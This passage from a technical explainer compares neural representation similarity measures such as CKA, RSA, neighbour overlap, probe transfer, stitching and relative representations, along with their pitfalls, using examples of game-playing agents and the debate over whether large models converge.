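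A variant called SVCCA discards the directions with the least variance, usually keeping enough to explain 99 percent of the variance, and then applies CCA. This makes the score less sensitive to noise, but stretching some directions more than others can now change it. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) used both SVCCA and CKA.

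Another argument against measures that ignore all invertible linear changes is that such changes can alter what a network does. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) gives the example of batch normalization, a standard operation that rescales each unit separately.

### Neighbour overlap

For each input, a researcher can list the *k* other inputs whose hidden states are nearest, do the same in the other network, and count how many the two lists share. Averaged over inputs, the share is

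$$\text{mKNN}(X, Y) = \frac{1}{nk} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big| N_k^X(i) \cap N_k^Y(i) \big|,$$

where $N_k^X(i)$ is the set of input *i*'s *k* nearest neighbours in the first network. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, used this measure for their main results. They argue that CKA is too strict for their purposes, because it also depends on exactly how similar the models judge unrelated things to be, such as an orange and Bill Gates.

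With *k* = 2, agent A's neighbours for partners 0, 1, 2 and 3 are {1, 2}, {0, 2}, {1, 3} and {1, 2}. Agent C's neighbours match A's for partners 0 and 1, but are {0, 1} for partner 2. For partner 3, C's other partners are all tied at distance 1, so the overlap is 0.75 or 0.88, depending on how the experimenter breaks the tie. Either score is weaker evidence of similarity than it looks, because two agents with unrelated memories would score 0.67 on average when each partner has only three possible neighbours.

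Any change that preserves the order of the distances also preserves the neighbours. Shi and colleagues use this to rank the measures by strictness. If two networks have the same distances up to a common factor, they must have the same order of distances, and if they have the same order, they must have the same neighbours. Neither implication holds in reverse. For example, agent D's distances are the square roots of A's (1, 1.41 and 1.73 where A's are 1, 2 and 3), so D has the same neighbours as A, but its CKA with A is below 1.

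| Measure | A and B | A and C | A and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, ordinary correlation | 1 | 0.45 | 0.997 |
| RSA, rank correlation | 1 | 0.42 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Squared canonical correlation | 1 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Neighbour overlap, *k* = 2 | 1 | 0.75 or 0.88 | 1 |

How similar two real networks appear can also depend on the measure. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026) compared five models, including Mamba, which is not a transformer. Pairs that included Mamba ranked lowest in a nearest-neighbour comparison, but the best linear map between any two models was between Mamba and SmolLM2, a transformer. This is probably because Mamba stretches some directions more than others. The paper suggests that Mamba's activations are rotated or scaled differently, but a rotation or uniform scaling would not have changed the nearest neighbours.

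### Carrying a probe from one agent to another

None of these scores refers to a particular variable, such as "defected three times". Probe transfer does. The procedure of Sadeghi and Becker, adapted here from language models to agents, works even when the agents have different numbers of units, and has five steps:

1. Replay the same histories to both agents, without labels for the variable, and record the hidden states $h_A$ and $h_B$.
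2. Fit a linear map from B's hidden states to A's by choosing *M* and *b* to minimise
$$\sum_x \| h_A(x) - M h_B(x) - b \|^2 + \alpha \|M\|_F^2.$$
*M* has one row for each of A's units and one column for each of B's. The penalty $\alpha$ keeps the weights small, and the experimenter sets its strength using histories held back from the fit.
3. Fit a probe $w_A$ on agent A, using the labels.
4. Convert the probe. Since $h_A \approx M h_B + b$,
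$$w_A \cdot h_A \approx (M^\top w_A) \cdot h_B + w_A \cdot b,$$
so the new weights are $M^\top w_A$, one for each of B's units.
5. Test the converted probe on B, using partners that played no part in steps 2 and 3.

In the example, A has one unit and B has two. With a negligible penalty, *M* is (0.12, 0.16), which turns B's (9, 12) back into 3. A's rule "count above 2.5" becomes "0.12 times the first number plus 0.16 times the second is above 2.5", and it classifies every partner correctly. The same probe transfers between A and C in both directions. The best linear estimate of A's count from C's mark is 1 when the mark is off and 3 when it is on, and only 3 exceeds 2.5. So a probe for one particular fact can transfer perfectly between two agents with a CKA of 0.6.

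Comparing deeper networks also requires choosing which layers to match. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) fits its maps between layers at a similar relative depth, because layers at different depths behave differently. A steering direction is a movement from one hidden state to another, so it is transferred with a map fitted from A to B, the opposite direction from the map used for a probe. Sadeghi and Becker fit the two maps separately, and neither is the inverse of the other. If the map is a pure rotation, the rules for probes and steering directions give the same result.

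Sadeghi and Becker score a probe by the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The 81 to 91 percent mentioned earlier is the transferred probe's advantage over 0.5 divided by that of the receiving model's own probe. Because the receiving models' own probes scored close to the maximum of 1, differences are hard to see in this ratio. On a scale with no maximum, the ratio was 65 to 79 percent.

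The ratio can also be high when an agent cannot fully make the distinction being probed. A probe for "defected at least once" is perfect on agent A. When transferred to agent C, it ranks a defector above the non-defector with probability 0.67. C's own best probe does no better, because C cannot tell partners 0, 1 and 2 apart, so the ratio is 1. An experimenter should report both probes' scores alongside the ratio.

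### Fitting the map without the labels

The procedure uses labels only for A's probe and for the final test. To see why, suppose an experimenter chose *M* to make the transferred probe predict B's labels as well as possible. Let *v* be any probe on B, and set

$$M = \frac{w_A v^\top}{\|w_A\|^2}.$$

Then $M^\top w_A = v$, so the right map can turn A's probe into any probe on B, including B's own best one. The transfer would succeed whenever the variable was decodable from B, even if the two agents had nothing in common, because the experimenter would have trained a new probe on B instead of transferring A's.

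Labels can also enter through the choice of partners. If the map from C to A is fitted on just two partners, those with 0 and 3 defections, multiplying C's mark by 3 gives A's count exactly, and the two agents seem to share a code. But the map wrongly predicts a count of 0 for partners with 1 and 2 defections. The test therefore needs new kinds of partner as well as new games with familiar ones.

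Held-out tests matter even more when the networks are wide. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* fitted maps with up to 2,048 × 2,048 adjustable weights on 128 inputs. With up to 2,048 weights for each output unit, a map can usually fit 128 inputs perfectly even if the two networks are unrelated. The paper therefore tested the maps on 32 inputs left out of the fit, by checking whether each mapped vector landed nearest to the other model's vector for the same input. The maps succeeded 70 to 97 percent of the time, against 3 percent by chance. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) runs the same test with an untrained map of the same design as a control, to check that success comes from what the map has learned.

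Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps on 12,800 neutral texts from Wikipedia. The maps explained 48 to 70 percent of the variance in the receiving model's hidden states on new neutral text, but only 13 to 47 percent on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. Some of the loss in the transferred directions may therefore come from the maps rather than from differences between the models.

Game-playing agents have no obvious equivalent of neutral text. An experimenter can instead replay histories in which partners vary widely, withhold the labels, and save partners with different strategies for the test. Histories in which every partner gives equally often would be a worse choice, because nothing in them would show how the two agents' codes for giving correspond, and the penalty would set the relevant weights to zero. Transfer would then fail even between agents with identical codes.

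### Stitching

Stitching tests whether one network can use another's hidden states. The experimenter joins the early layers of one network, *f*, to the later layers of another, *g*, with a small connecting layer *s*:

$$F = g_{\text{late}} \circ s \circ f_{\text{early}}.$$

Model stitching could be applied to two agents by feeding one agent's memory of a partner through a trainable connection, the stitch, into the part of the other that chooses actions. The experimenter keeps both agents' weights fixed and trains only the stitch. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) keeps the stitch simple so that it can align the two representations but cannot do much of the task itself. The paper scores the result by the stitching penalty, which is the increase in error compared with the intact network that supplied the later layers. With agents, the loss of reward would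 be a natural substitute for the increase in error.

The penalty depends on how the receiving agent uses its memory. If agent A defects only against partners who have defected three times, C's mark is all it needs, and the penalty is zero. If A defects against anyone with two or more defections, any linear stitch will make it treat at least one of the four partners wrongly, because C's memory is the same for partners 0, 1 and 2.

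A successful stitch does not guarantee that the representations match. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, extended the method to layers of different shapes. They found that in small image-recognition networks, a late layer of one network could feed a much earlier layer of another with high accuracy, even though the earlier layer normally receives far less processed input. They suspect that the stitch finds an input unlike the layer's usual one that happens to produce the right answers. This resembles the problem with labelled maps, because training the stitch on the task lets it pick out whatever helps with the task.

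One remedy is to fit the connecting map on the hidden states alone, as in probe transfer, and then test whether the combined network works. Stitching and probe transfer are closely related. For example, *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) fits linear maps between language models and uses them to transfer both probes and steering directions.

### Relative representations

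Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication*, avoid fitting a map altogether. They choose a set of anchors, which are inputs that both networks receive, and describe every other input by how similar its hidden state is to each anchor's:

$$r(x) = \big(\cos(h(x), h(a_1)),\; \dots,\; \cos(h(x), h(a_m))\big).$$

Each network's similarities are calculated in its own hidden space, but the resulting lists have the same length and their entries have the same meaning. Cosines depend only on angles, so rotating or rescaling the hidden states does not change the similarities. Shifting the hidden states does change them, which is a reason to centre the states first.

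Moschella and colleagues tried this on two sets of word vectors, FastText and Word2Vec, using 300 words as anchors. The two vectors for the same word looked unrelated when compared directly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.01, but the similarity was 0.86 when they were described relative to the anchors.

For social agents, the anchors could be a few standard partners, such as an unconditional cooperator, a constant defector and a tit-for-tat player. In the four-partner example, take the partner with three defections as the only anchor. After centring, agents A and B both describe the four partners as −1, −1, 1 and 1, while agent C describes them as −1, −1, −1 and 1. The comparison correctly groups A with B, but A's relative description no longer distinguishes partners 2 and 3, as its own memory does, because cosine similarity ignores a vector's length. This matters most for quantities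 that an agent stores as a length along one direction, as it might store a running count. Moschella and colleagues allow other similarity functions, and distances to the anchors would preserve the count.

Relative representations also make it possible to stitch networks together without training a stitch. If an agent's later layers have learned to work from relative representations, they can use another agent's relative representations directly. Success is then stronger evidence that the two agents' representations are similar than success with a trained stitch, because no part of the connection was fitted to the task.

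### Which sense of sameness does each measure test?

The table shows which measures correspond to each meaning of "same" introduced at the start: the same moves, information, geometry or function. The entries for RSA and neighbour overlap apply when distances are Euclidean, and the entry for probe transfer applies when the penalty is negligible.

| Measure | Changes that leave the score the same | What a high score indicates |
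|---|---|---|
| Agreement of moves | Any internal change that leaves the agent's choices alone | Same behaviour in the situations tested |
| A separate probe on each agent | Any invertible linear map | Both agents hold the information, perhaps in unrelated forms |
| Canonical correlation | Any invertible linear map | Much the same information overall, if inputs far outnumber units |
| Probe transfer | Any invertible linear map | Same information about one chosen variable, in corresponding directions |
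| RSA | Rotation, rescaling, shift | Same geometry across all pairs of partners |
| Linear CKA | Rotation, rescaling, shift | Same geometry, mainly along the directions of greatest variance |
| Neighbour overlap | Any change that preserves the order of distances | Same local geometry |
| Relative representations | Rotation, rescaling | Same geometry as seen from the anchors |
| Stitching | Any change that the stitch can undo | Same function, in that one agent can act on the other's memory |

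## When does a similarity score mislead?

A similarity score can be high for two agents with unrelated memories or low for two with the same memories. Researchers who compare large vision and language models have run into both problems. They disagree about whether those models converge, largely because they disagree about how high a score must be to exceed chance.

### Do large models converge?

Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that networks trained on different data and objectives are converging to a shared statistical model of reality, an idea they called the Platonic representation hypothesis. They compared 78 vision models by how much the models agreed on which images were close to each other, and found that models that solved more tasks were more alike. They also gave captions to language models and the matching pictures to vision models. The better a language model was at predicting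 text, the more its neighbouring captions matched a vision model's neighbouring pictures. They suggest that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, and that larger networks are more likely to find the best one.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, asked what unrelated models would have scored. To find out, they shuffle the inputs of one model, so that each caption goes with a random picture, and compute the score again. After a few hundred shuffles they take the value $\tau$ that only 5 percent of the scores exceed, and rescale the original score *s*:

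$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{s_{\max} - \tau},\ 0\right).$$

A calibrated score of 0 means no more agreement than chance would often produce, and a perfect score stays at 1.

In the four-partner example, agent A stores how often its partner has defected, agent C stores only whether the partner has defected three times, and their CKA is 0.6. Shuffling C's hidden states across partners makes each partner equally likely to be labeled the three-time defector. The CKA is 0.6 when the label falls on the first or last partner and 0.07 when it falls on either of the others, so half of all random pairings score as high as the true one. Even the perfect score of agents A and B occurs in 2 of the 24 possible orders (the original and its reverse), or about 8 percent, so no score from only four partners could pass a test at the 5 percent level.

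Shi and colleagues give the average CKA over all shuffles of *n* inputs as

$$\frac{\sqrt{D_X D_Y}}{n-1},$$

where $D_X$ and $D_Y$ are the effective dimensions of the two models, roughly the number of directions along which their hidden states vary appreciably. Two unrelated agents with an effective dimension of 20 would average 0.2 on 101 histories and 0.02 on 1,001. Larger models tend to have wider layers, so their CKA can rise with size even if they have nothing more in common. The average for neighbour overlap is *k*/(*n* − 1) at any width, or about 1 percent for ten neighbours among the 1,024 captioned pictures in this dispute.

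Model depth also inflates similarity scores. Researchers seldom know which layers to compare, so they often try every pair and report the highest score, and deeper models have more pairs that could match by chance. Gröger and colleagues correct for this by applying each shuffle to all the layers of one model and taking the highest score from that shuffle. Researchers who report the highest score across rounds of a game or training checkpoints need the same correction.

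Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, calibration cut the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Pairs with more capable language models shared more neighbours, but the distances between those neighbours did not become more similar. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an Aristotelian representation hypothesis, that models converge only in their local neighbourhoods.

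Shi and colleagues replied in October 2026 that calibrating a maximum over layers can itself remove a trend. The threshold $\tau$ tends to follow the pair of layers with the highest chance score, which need not be the pair that agrees best. Suppose a small model's best score is 0.3 with a threshold of 0.1, and a larger model's is 0.4 with a threshold of 0.3. The raw score rises with size, but the calibrated score falls from 0.22 to 0.14. They measured the trend as the rank correlation between a score and the language model's size, averaged over 17 vision models:

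| Language models | Parameters (billions) | Trend in raw CKA | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.07 to 6.9 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Pythia's trend remained because its raw scores grew faster than the threshold. When Shi and colleagues calibrated CKA at a layer fixed in advance, halfway through the model or at the end, the trend kept its sign in all four families.

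That doesn't rule out global convergence, but it doesn't show that it happens either. The comparison included only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, too few for a significant trend. Shi and colleagues had also predicted that LLaMA-1 would keep its trend if they calibrated each pair of layers before taking the maximum, but the trend reversed again, to −0.88. Even the local result can reverse when the data are prepared differently. Halfway through the BLOOMZ models, the trend in neighbour overlap was 0.84 when extreme values were clipped, as in the original preparation, and −0.92 when they weren't.

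### Passing one test and failing another

Shi and colleagues argue that the rival hypotheses conflict partly because they rest on tests of different strength. In their ranking, described earlier, the weakest measures require only the same neighbours, stronger ones require the same order of distances, and the strongest require the same distances up to a common factor. The Platonic hypothesis, taken literally, is stronger still because it requires the distances themselves to agree, but the main evidence for it is neighbour overlap.

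Two of these tests can give very different scores for the same pair of agents. Suppose two agents meet 101 partners who have each given a different number of times, from 0 to 100. The first agent stores the number. The second places all the partners almost equally far apart, with very slightly smaller distances between those whose numbers are closer. The two agents agree perfectly on neighbours and on the order of all distances, but their CKA is only about 0.1. An experimenter who reported only one of the two scores would hide either the agreement or the difference.

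*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) compares spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect all the inputs, and Shi and colleagues report that it finds global convergence this way. Comparing trees is neither a stronger nor a weaker test than comparing neighbours, because two models can share their neighbours and have different trees, or the reverse. In practice the tree adds little, because it always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. These nearest-neighbour links made up about 88 percent of the links that the vision and language models shared.

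The number of inputs also affects the score. The median overlap between the ten nearest neighbours in vision and language models fell from 0.091 on 256 images to 0.0085 on 16,384. In a larger set the ten nearest images are much closer, so the overlap depends on finer distinctions. However, the score on 16,384 images was about 14 times the chance level, compared with about twice chance on 256. Scores from different numbers of histories are easier to compare if the number of neighbours grows in proportion to the number of histories.

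### Shared inputs make untrained networks look alike

Shuffling tests whether two networks are related at all. Even untrained networks are related when they receive the same histories, because similar inputs tend to produce similar activations. In EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026), Brbić asks why a measure should find any similarity between two random models that have never seen data. Calibration removes similarity that arises by chance, but not similarity from shared inputs.

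Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) report a misleading score in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*. They made two scrambled copies of an image-recognition network by adding large random numbers to its weights. In the first layer, the scrambled copies had a CKA of 0.99 on 20 images, higher than the 0.95 between the intact network and a version with further training. Cui and colleagues then removed the part of each network's similarity table that they could predict from the similarity of the images themselves. After this correction, the scrambled pair scored 0.43 and the trained pair scored 0.72.

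Subtracting the input similarities is a risky correction when the variable of interest is a record of the inputs. An agent that stored each of its partner's moves in a separate unit would have the same similarity table as the moves. The subtraction would then leave nothing to compare, even between two agents with perfect memories.

A safer control is to compare against untrained networks with the same architectures and histories, using several seeds. Cui and colleagues built such a baseline from 50 random networks and checked how many of 50 trained pairs scored clearly above it. With ordinary CKA, nearly all the pairs did so in the early blocks of layers, but in the fourth of eight blocks either none or 28 percent did, depending on how the networks were randomised. With the corrected version, all the pairs did so in the fourth block and almost none in the later blocks. A failure to beat the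 untrained baseline can therefore mean that the measure is not sensitive enough.

### Position and elapsed time can dominate the score

The extra weight that CKA gives to high-variance directions can be extreme. Suppose two kitchen agents both represent their own position, with a variance of 10, and each has a memory of its partner, with a variance of 1. Let the two memories be completely unrelated. CKA squares the variances, so the score is

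$$\frac{10^2}{10^2 + 1^2} \approx 0.99.$$

*Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) explains the squaring and compares CKA with a score related to Procrustes analysis, which rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible. That score adds the variances without squaring them. Here it would be 10/11, or 0.91, which is lower than the CKA score but still too high to suggest that the partner memories differ.

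The same weighting can hide the loss of useful information. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) report in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* that *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) deleted the low-variance directions from a network's representations. They report that this made probes significantly less accurate but barely changed the CKA score.

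An experimenter can predict each unit's activity from position and other nuisance variables, subtract the prediction, and compare what remains. In the kitchen example, the CKA would then fall from 0.99 to 0. Removing the effect of elapsed time also removes part of the partner's record, because a partner's total number of gifts tends to grow with the number of rounds. Comparing all histories at the same round avoids this.

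Correlation between rounds also complicates the shuffling. If an experimenter records 50 rounds from each of 100 games, the 5,000 hidden states are not independent samples. A hidden state usually changes little from one round to the next, so consecutive rounds will be close together in both agents' representations, whatever the agents remember about their partners. Shuffling the 5,000 states individually destroys this similarity and underestimates the chance level. Gröger and colleagues warn that grouped samples need restricted shuffles. For games, the experimenter can shuffle whole games and keep the rounds within each game in order. The shuffled pairs then keep the similarity due to elapsed time, so only similarity beyond that raises the score above chance.

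### The partner's record and the agent's own reward

In the donation game with a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, an agent's total payoff is 2*k* − *g*, where *k* is the number of gifts it has received from its partner and *g* is the number it has given. Suppose one agent remembers only *k* and another remembers only its own payoff. If *k* and *g* are independent and have equal variance, the CKA between the two agents is 0.8. Shuffling would not expose the mistake of concluding that the agents remember the same thing, because the two quantities are correlated.

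When replaying histories, the experimenter can choose both players' moves and so break the correlation between the agent's payoff and how often its partner gave. One way is to have the agent make about two gifts for each one it receives, with random variation around that number. The two agents' CKA on such histories would be close to 0. The experimenter could instead subtract the part of each hidden state that the agent's payoff predicts, which would leave nothing of the second agent's hidden states.

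Halvagal and colleagues checked for a similar overlap in their maze by grouping positions by the maze's symmetry and by the best action. Of the pairs of positions equivalent by symmetry, 62 percent also shared a best action, but only 5 percent of the pairs that shared a best action were equivalent by symmetry. The maze's symmetry therefore could not explain a high similarity among positions with the same best action, although shared best actions could explain a high similarity among symmetric positions. A study of social agents could report the corresponding percentages for partners with equal records and games with equal rewards.

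### Similar behaviour produces similar games

If two agents both cooperate with anyone who cooperates, their own games will consist mostly of mutual cooperation. Hidden states recorded during those games will look alike because the agents have seen nearly the same thing, so the similarity score can be high even if the agents represent their partners differently.

Replaying identical histories to every agent prevents this, provided the set doesn't favour one of them. Histories from one agent's games are familiar to that agent but may be strange to the others. A better set combines games from every agent with games between scripted players. A replay can also take an agent through moves it would never make, and its hidden state may then be unlike any that arose in training, so scores for familiar and unfamiliar histories should be reported separately.

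Rare histories can also distort the score. Davari and colleagues prove that moving a single input far enough from the others in one of two otherwise identical representations can make their CKA collapse. The score is inflated if both agents place the same history very far from the rest, because that one shared feature dominates both tables. If 99 histories are of steady cooperation and one is of constant defection, a high CKA might show only that both agents distinguish the defector from the cooperators. Recomputing the score with each type of partner left out in turn would reveal this.

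### The same memory can score low

Similarity scores can also be too low when networks store more features than they have units, which is called superposition. The features then share units, and each network may distribute them differently.

Suppose two agents each store the same three independent facts about a partner in two units. The first represents them as three directions 120 degrees apart. The second reverses one of these directions, so that a fast partner, for example, gets a negative value instead of a positive one. If each agent had three units and stored the facts in directions at right angles, this reversal would not affect CKA. With two units, CKA falls to 0.56, and the best linear map from one agent to the other explains only 56 percent of the variance, so probe transfer can suffer from the same problem. Yet if only one fact applies at a time, each agent can still identify it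 from the direction of its hidden state.

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) derives the general result for two networks that store the same *n* features in *m* units through unrelated random arrangements. When *m* is much smaller than *n*, RSA and linear CKA are both about *m*/*n*. With 1,000 features and 100 units, for example, both scores would be about 0.1. In the paper's simulations, some pairs of networks that shared only part of their features scored higher than pairs that shared all of them, because the fully matching pairs had to fit their features into fewer units.

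Trained networks do arrange features differently. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, trained small networks to store 64 features in 8, 16 or 32 units, with two seeds for each size. On the features that both networks stored, almost every unit correlated below 0.5 with its best match in the other network. Separating the features with sparse autoencoders sharply raised the matching score for the networks with 16 and 32 units, well above a control with an untrained autoencoder. It lowered the score for those with 8 units, perhaps because the two seeds had stored different features.

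The method is less certain to work on real models. Liu and colleagues found higher agreement between separated features in most comparisons of pretrained vision models, but they had trained the autoencoders jointly to predict each model's activations from the other's, which favours agreement. Training the autoencoders separately avoids this bias but may split the same activations into different features. The theory also assumes that features vary independently, but facts about a partner are often correlated.

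Duplicated features can lower the score even without superposition. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that two networks can match exactly in their essential features and still have a low CKA because one scales or duplicates some of them. For example, if two agents store a partner's record and their own position with equal variance, but one agent keeps ten copies of the record, their CKA is 0.77.

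Similarity scores can also understate what two networks share when the shared feature is complex. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), two networks that both computed whether a sum was odd or even looked less alike under RSA than either did to a network that computed only simple features. Simple features took up more of the variance and so drove the comparison. Agents that track the same complicated thing about a partner, such as its strategy, could look different for the same reason. In *Representation biases* (2025), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues point to homomorphic encryption as an extreme case. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted data, so the stored patterns need not resemble the quantities in the calculation.

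Davari and colleagues retrained an image-recognition network to preserve its outputs while making the CKA between all its layers as high as possible, and then as low as possible. Its accuracy fell from 85.9 percent to 85.5 and 85.4 percent. This shows that CKA only loosely constrains what a network does. It doesn't show that typical scores are arbitrary, because ordinary training doesn't aim to change CKA. Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures, and Klabunde and colleagues report that no measure was consistently best at tracking differences in behaviour.

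A low score is easier to interpret if the experimenter knows what score two agents would get if they stored the same information. The experimenter can estimate this by training two small networks, with different seeds and the same number of units as the agents, to store the same list of facts about partners. If those networks score 0.3, a score of 0.3 between the agents is no evidence that they remember different things.

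## Which facts about a partner must every capable agent track?

The theory of optimal prediction gives a reason to expect two agents' representations to agree, whereas a similarity score can only show that they do. An agent that predicts its partner as well as possible must keep certain information about the past, whatever its architecture or random seed, and it can discard the rest without predicting any worse.

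### Belief states

Suppose two histories imply different odds for what the partner will do later. If an agent has the same hidden state after both, it will make the same predictions, and they will be wrong for at least one of the histories. An optimal predictor must therefore have a different hidden state after each. It can use the same state for histories that imply the same odds for everything to come.

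A belief state is the list of probabilities that a Bayesian observer would assign to the hidden possibilities, such as which type of partner this is, given the history so far. It keeps every distinction that matters for the future, which makes it what statisticians call a sufficient statistic. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) uses "belief state" for any summary $b_t$ of the history with this property:

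$$\mathbb{E}[f(\text{future}) \mid b_t] = \mathbb{E}[f(\text{future}) \mid \text{history}] \quad \text{for every bounded function } f.$$

The complete history also satisfies this condition, so the theory sets a minimum for what an agent remembers but no maximum. The minimum is higher for some architectures. A recurrent network carries information forward only in its hidden state, so that state must preserve whatever will matter in any later round. A transformer can reread the whole history at each step, so its output needs to contain only what is relevant to the next prediction.

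### One number for two kinds of partner

In each round of a game, let the agent move first and the partner reply. The partner is either a reciprocator, which answers cooperation with cooperation with probability 0.9, or a near-constant defector, which does so with probability 0.1. The agent thinks both equally likely at the start and always cooperates. By Bayes' rule, each cooperative reply multiplies the odds that the partner is a reciprocator by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each defection divides them by 9. After *C* cooperations and *D* defections,

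$$\ln \frac{P(\text{reciprocator})}{P(\text{defector})} = (C - D)\ln 9.$$

The agent needs to track only *C* − *D*, the number of cooperations minus the number of defections. It can forget the order of the replies and how many there were. For example, it is as confident after three cooperations and one defection as after two cooperations.

Suppose one agent stores the probability that the partner is a reciprocator, and another stores the log-odds.

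| *C* − *D* | Log-odds | Probability of a reciprocator | Chance that the next reply is cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2.20 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 4.39 | 0.988 | 0.890 |
| 3 | 6.59 | 0.999 | 0.899 |

Both agents put the partners in the same order, and either number can be calculated from the other. But the log-odds agent spaces the four partners evenly, while for the probability agent the first gap is 37 times as wide as the last. Their CKA on these partners is 0.76. The agents also differ in which two partners are nearest to the one in the second row. For the log-odds agent, they are the partners directly above and below it, and for the probability agent, they are the two below it. Optimal prediction requires both agents to represent the same information but doesn't determine the geometry. The probability *p* is convenient for prediction because the chance of a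 cooperative reply is a linear function of it, 0.1 + 0.8*p*, whereas log-odds are easier to update because every reply adds or subtracts the same amount.

The right summary depends on which partners the agent may meet. If the defector cooperated 30 percent of the time, each cooperation would add ln 3 to the log-odds that the partner is a reciprocator, and each defection would subtract ln 7. Two cooperations would then be stronger evidence of a reciprocator than three cooperations and a defection. If each partner had its own fixed rate of cooperation, anywhere from 0 to 1, the agent would need to count both cooperations and defections. If the partners are also learning, the range of partners can settle into many different equilibria.

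The agent's own moves matter as well. Suppose reciprocators and defectors both answer a defection with cooperation only 10 percent of the time. Replies to the agent's defections then give no evidence of the partner's type, and an agent that counted every reply would mistake a retaliating reciprocator for a defector. So to predict optimally, an agent needs to keep only the part of the partner's contribution history that distinguishes between the partners it might be facing.

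Playing well can require even less. Suppose a gift costs the giver 1 and brings the receiver 3, and the agent cares only about the current round. It expects 3(0.1 + 0.8*p*) − 1 from cooperating and 0.3 from defecting, so it cooperates when *p* is above 5/12. It therefore cooperates until the partner has defected more often than it has cooperated, and then defects permanently, because defecting gives it no further evidence about the partner. From then on, it needs to remember only that it has switched to defecting, and can forget everything else about the partner without losing any reward.

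### Do trained networks hold belief states?

Modern work on this question began with Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They trained a small transformer to predict symbols from a process with three hidden states. An ideal observer of such a process updates its beliefs $\eta$ after each symbol *x* by

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}},$$

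where $T^{(x)}$ holds the probability of moving from each hidden state to each other one while emitting *x*, and the denominator makes the new beliefs add up to 1. In the partner example the type never changes, so the matrix for a cooperative reply has 0.9 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and it turns beliefs of (0.5, 0.5) into (0.9, 0.1).

Shai and colleagues used a process whose hidden state keeps changing, and the possible beliefs about that state form a fractal inside a triangle. They fitted a linear map to predict those beliefs from the transformer's residual stream, a vector of 64 numbers to which each layer adds its output. The map reproduced the fractal, even when they fitted it on 20 percent of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the map's output collapsed to a point.

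A second process had 36 belief states, many of which gave the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones. The transformer represented these states differently. Distances in its representation closely followed distances between belief states ($R^2$ = 0.95) and only loosely followed distances between next-symbol predictions (0.31). For this process, the beliefs could be read only from all the layers together, not from the last layer alone.

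Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, repeated the test on transformers, LSTMs, GRUs and plain recurrent networks. All four matched the predicted geometry after training, while untrained networks matched it poorly. This is the closest this line of work comes to showing convergence across architectures, but the match was measured through a separate linear map for each network, fitted to the correct beliefs. Like any separately fitted probes, these maps show that the networks hold the same information, but not that they share a geometry.

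*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (Brenner, Knösche and Scherf, 2026) compared transformers and recurrent networks trained to predict the steps of a random walk that had to reach a fixed endpoint (or one of two) after 20 moves. Position and elapsed time are a sufficient statistic for this task. Both kinds of network encoded that statistic and predicted essentially as well as possible, but the CKA similarity between them was only about 0.5 to 0.7 on two versions of the task, and lower on the third. Similarity was uniformly high among recurrent networks of different types and sizes. Three simple functions of position and time accounted for 86 to 99 percent of the variance in the transformers' activations just after the first attention step, but only 48 to 79 percent in the recurrent networks. The transformers also distinguished between positions that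 implied the same next step, so networks may represent distinctions that the task does not require.

A single network can use more than one format. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues found a different fractal halfway through a one-layer transformer (*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, 2025). Attention can only add up separate corrections from each earlier symbol, and the next part of the layer converts the total into proper beliefs. Mohammadpour and Franke trained 45 tiny transformers on a task much like the partner example (*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, 2026). Each effect the network saw shifted the log-odds of a hidden cause by a fixed amount, which was ln 9 in one condition. The networks first formed a coordinate for the direction of the evidence, and a final normalisation step turned it into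 approximate probabilities. Two agents could therefore look different only because an experimenter compared them at different depths.

Untrained networks are again an important control. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026), probes recovered beliefs from trained transformers with an $R^2$ of 0.78 to 0.93, but they did about as well on an untrained transformer. In the partner example, the log-odds are a sum over replies, so a linear probe could compute them from any network that passes the replies along.

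### A network that watches two agents interact

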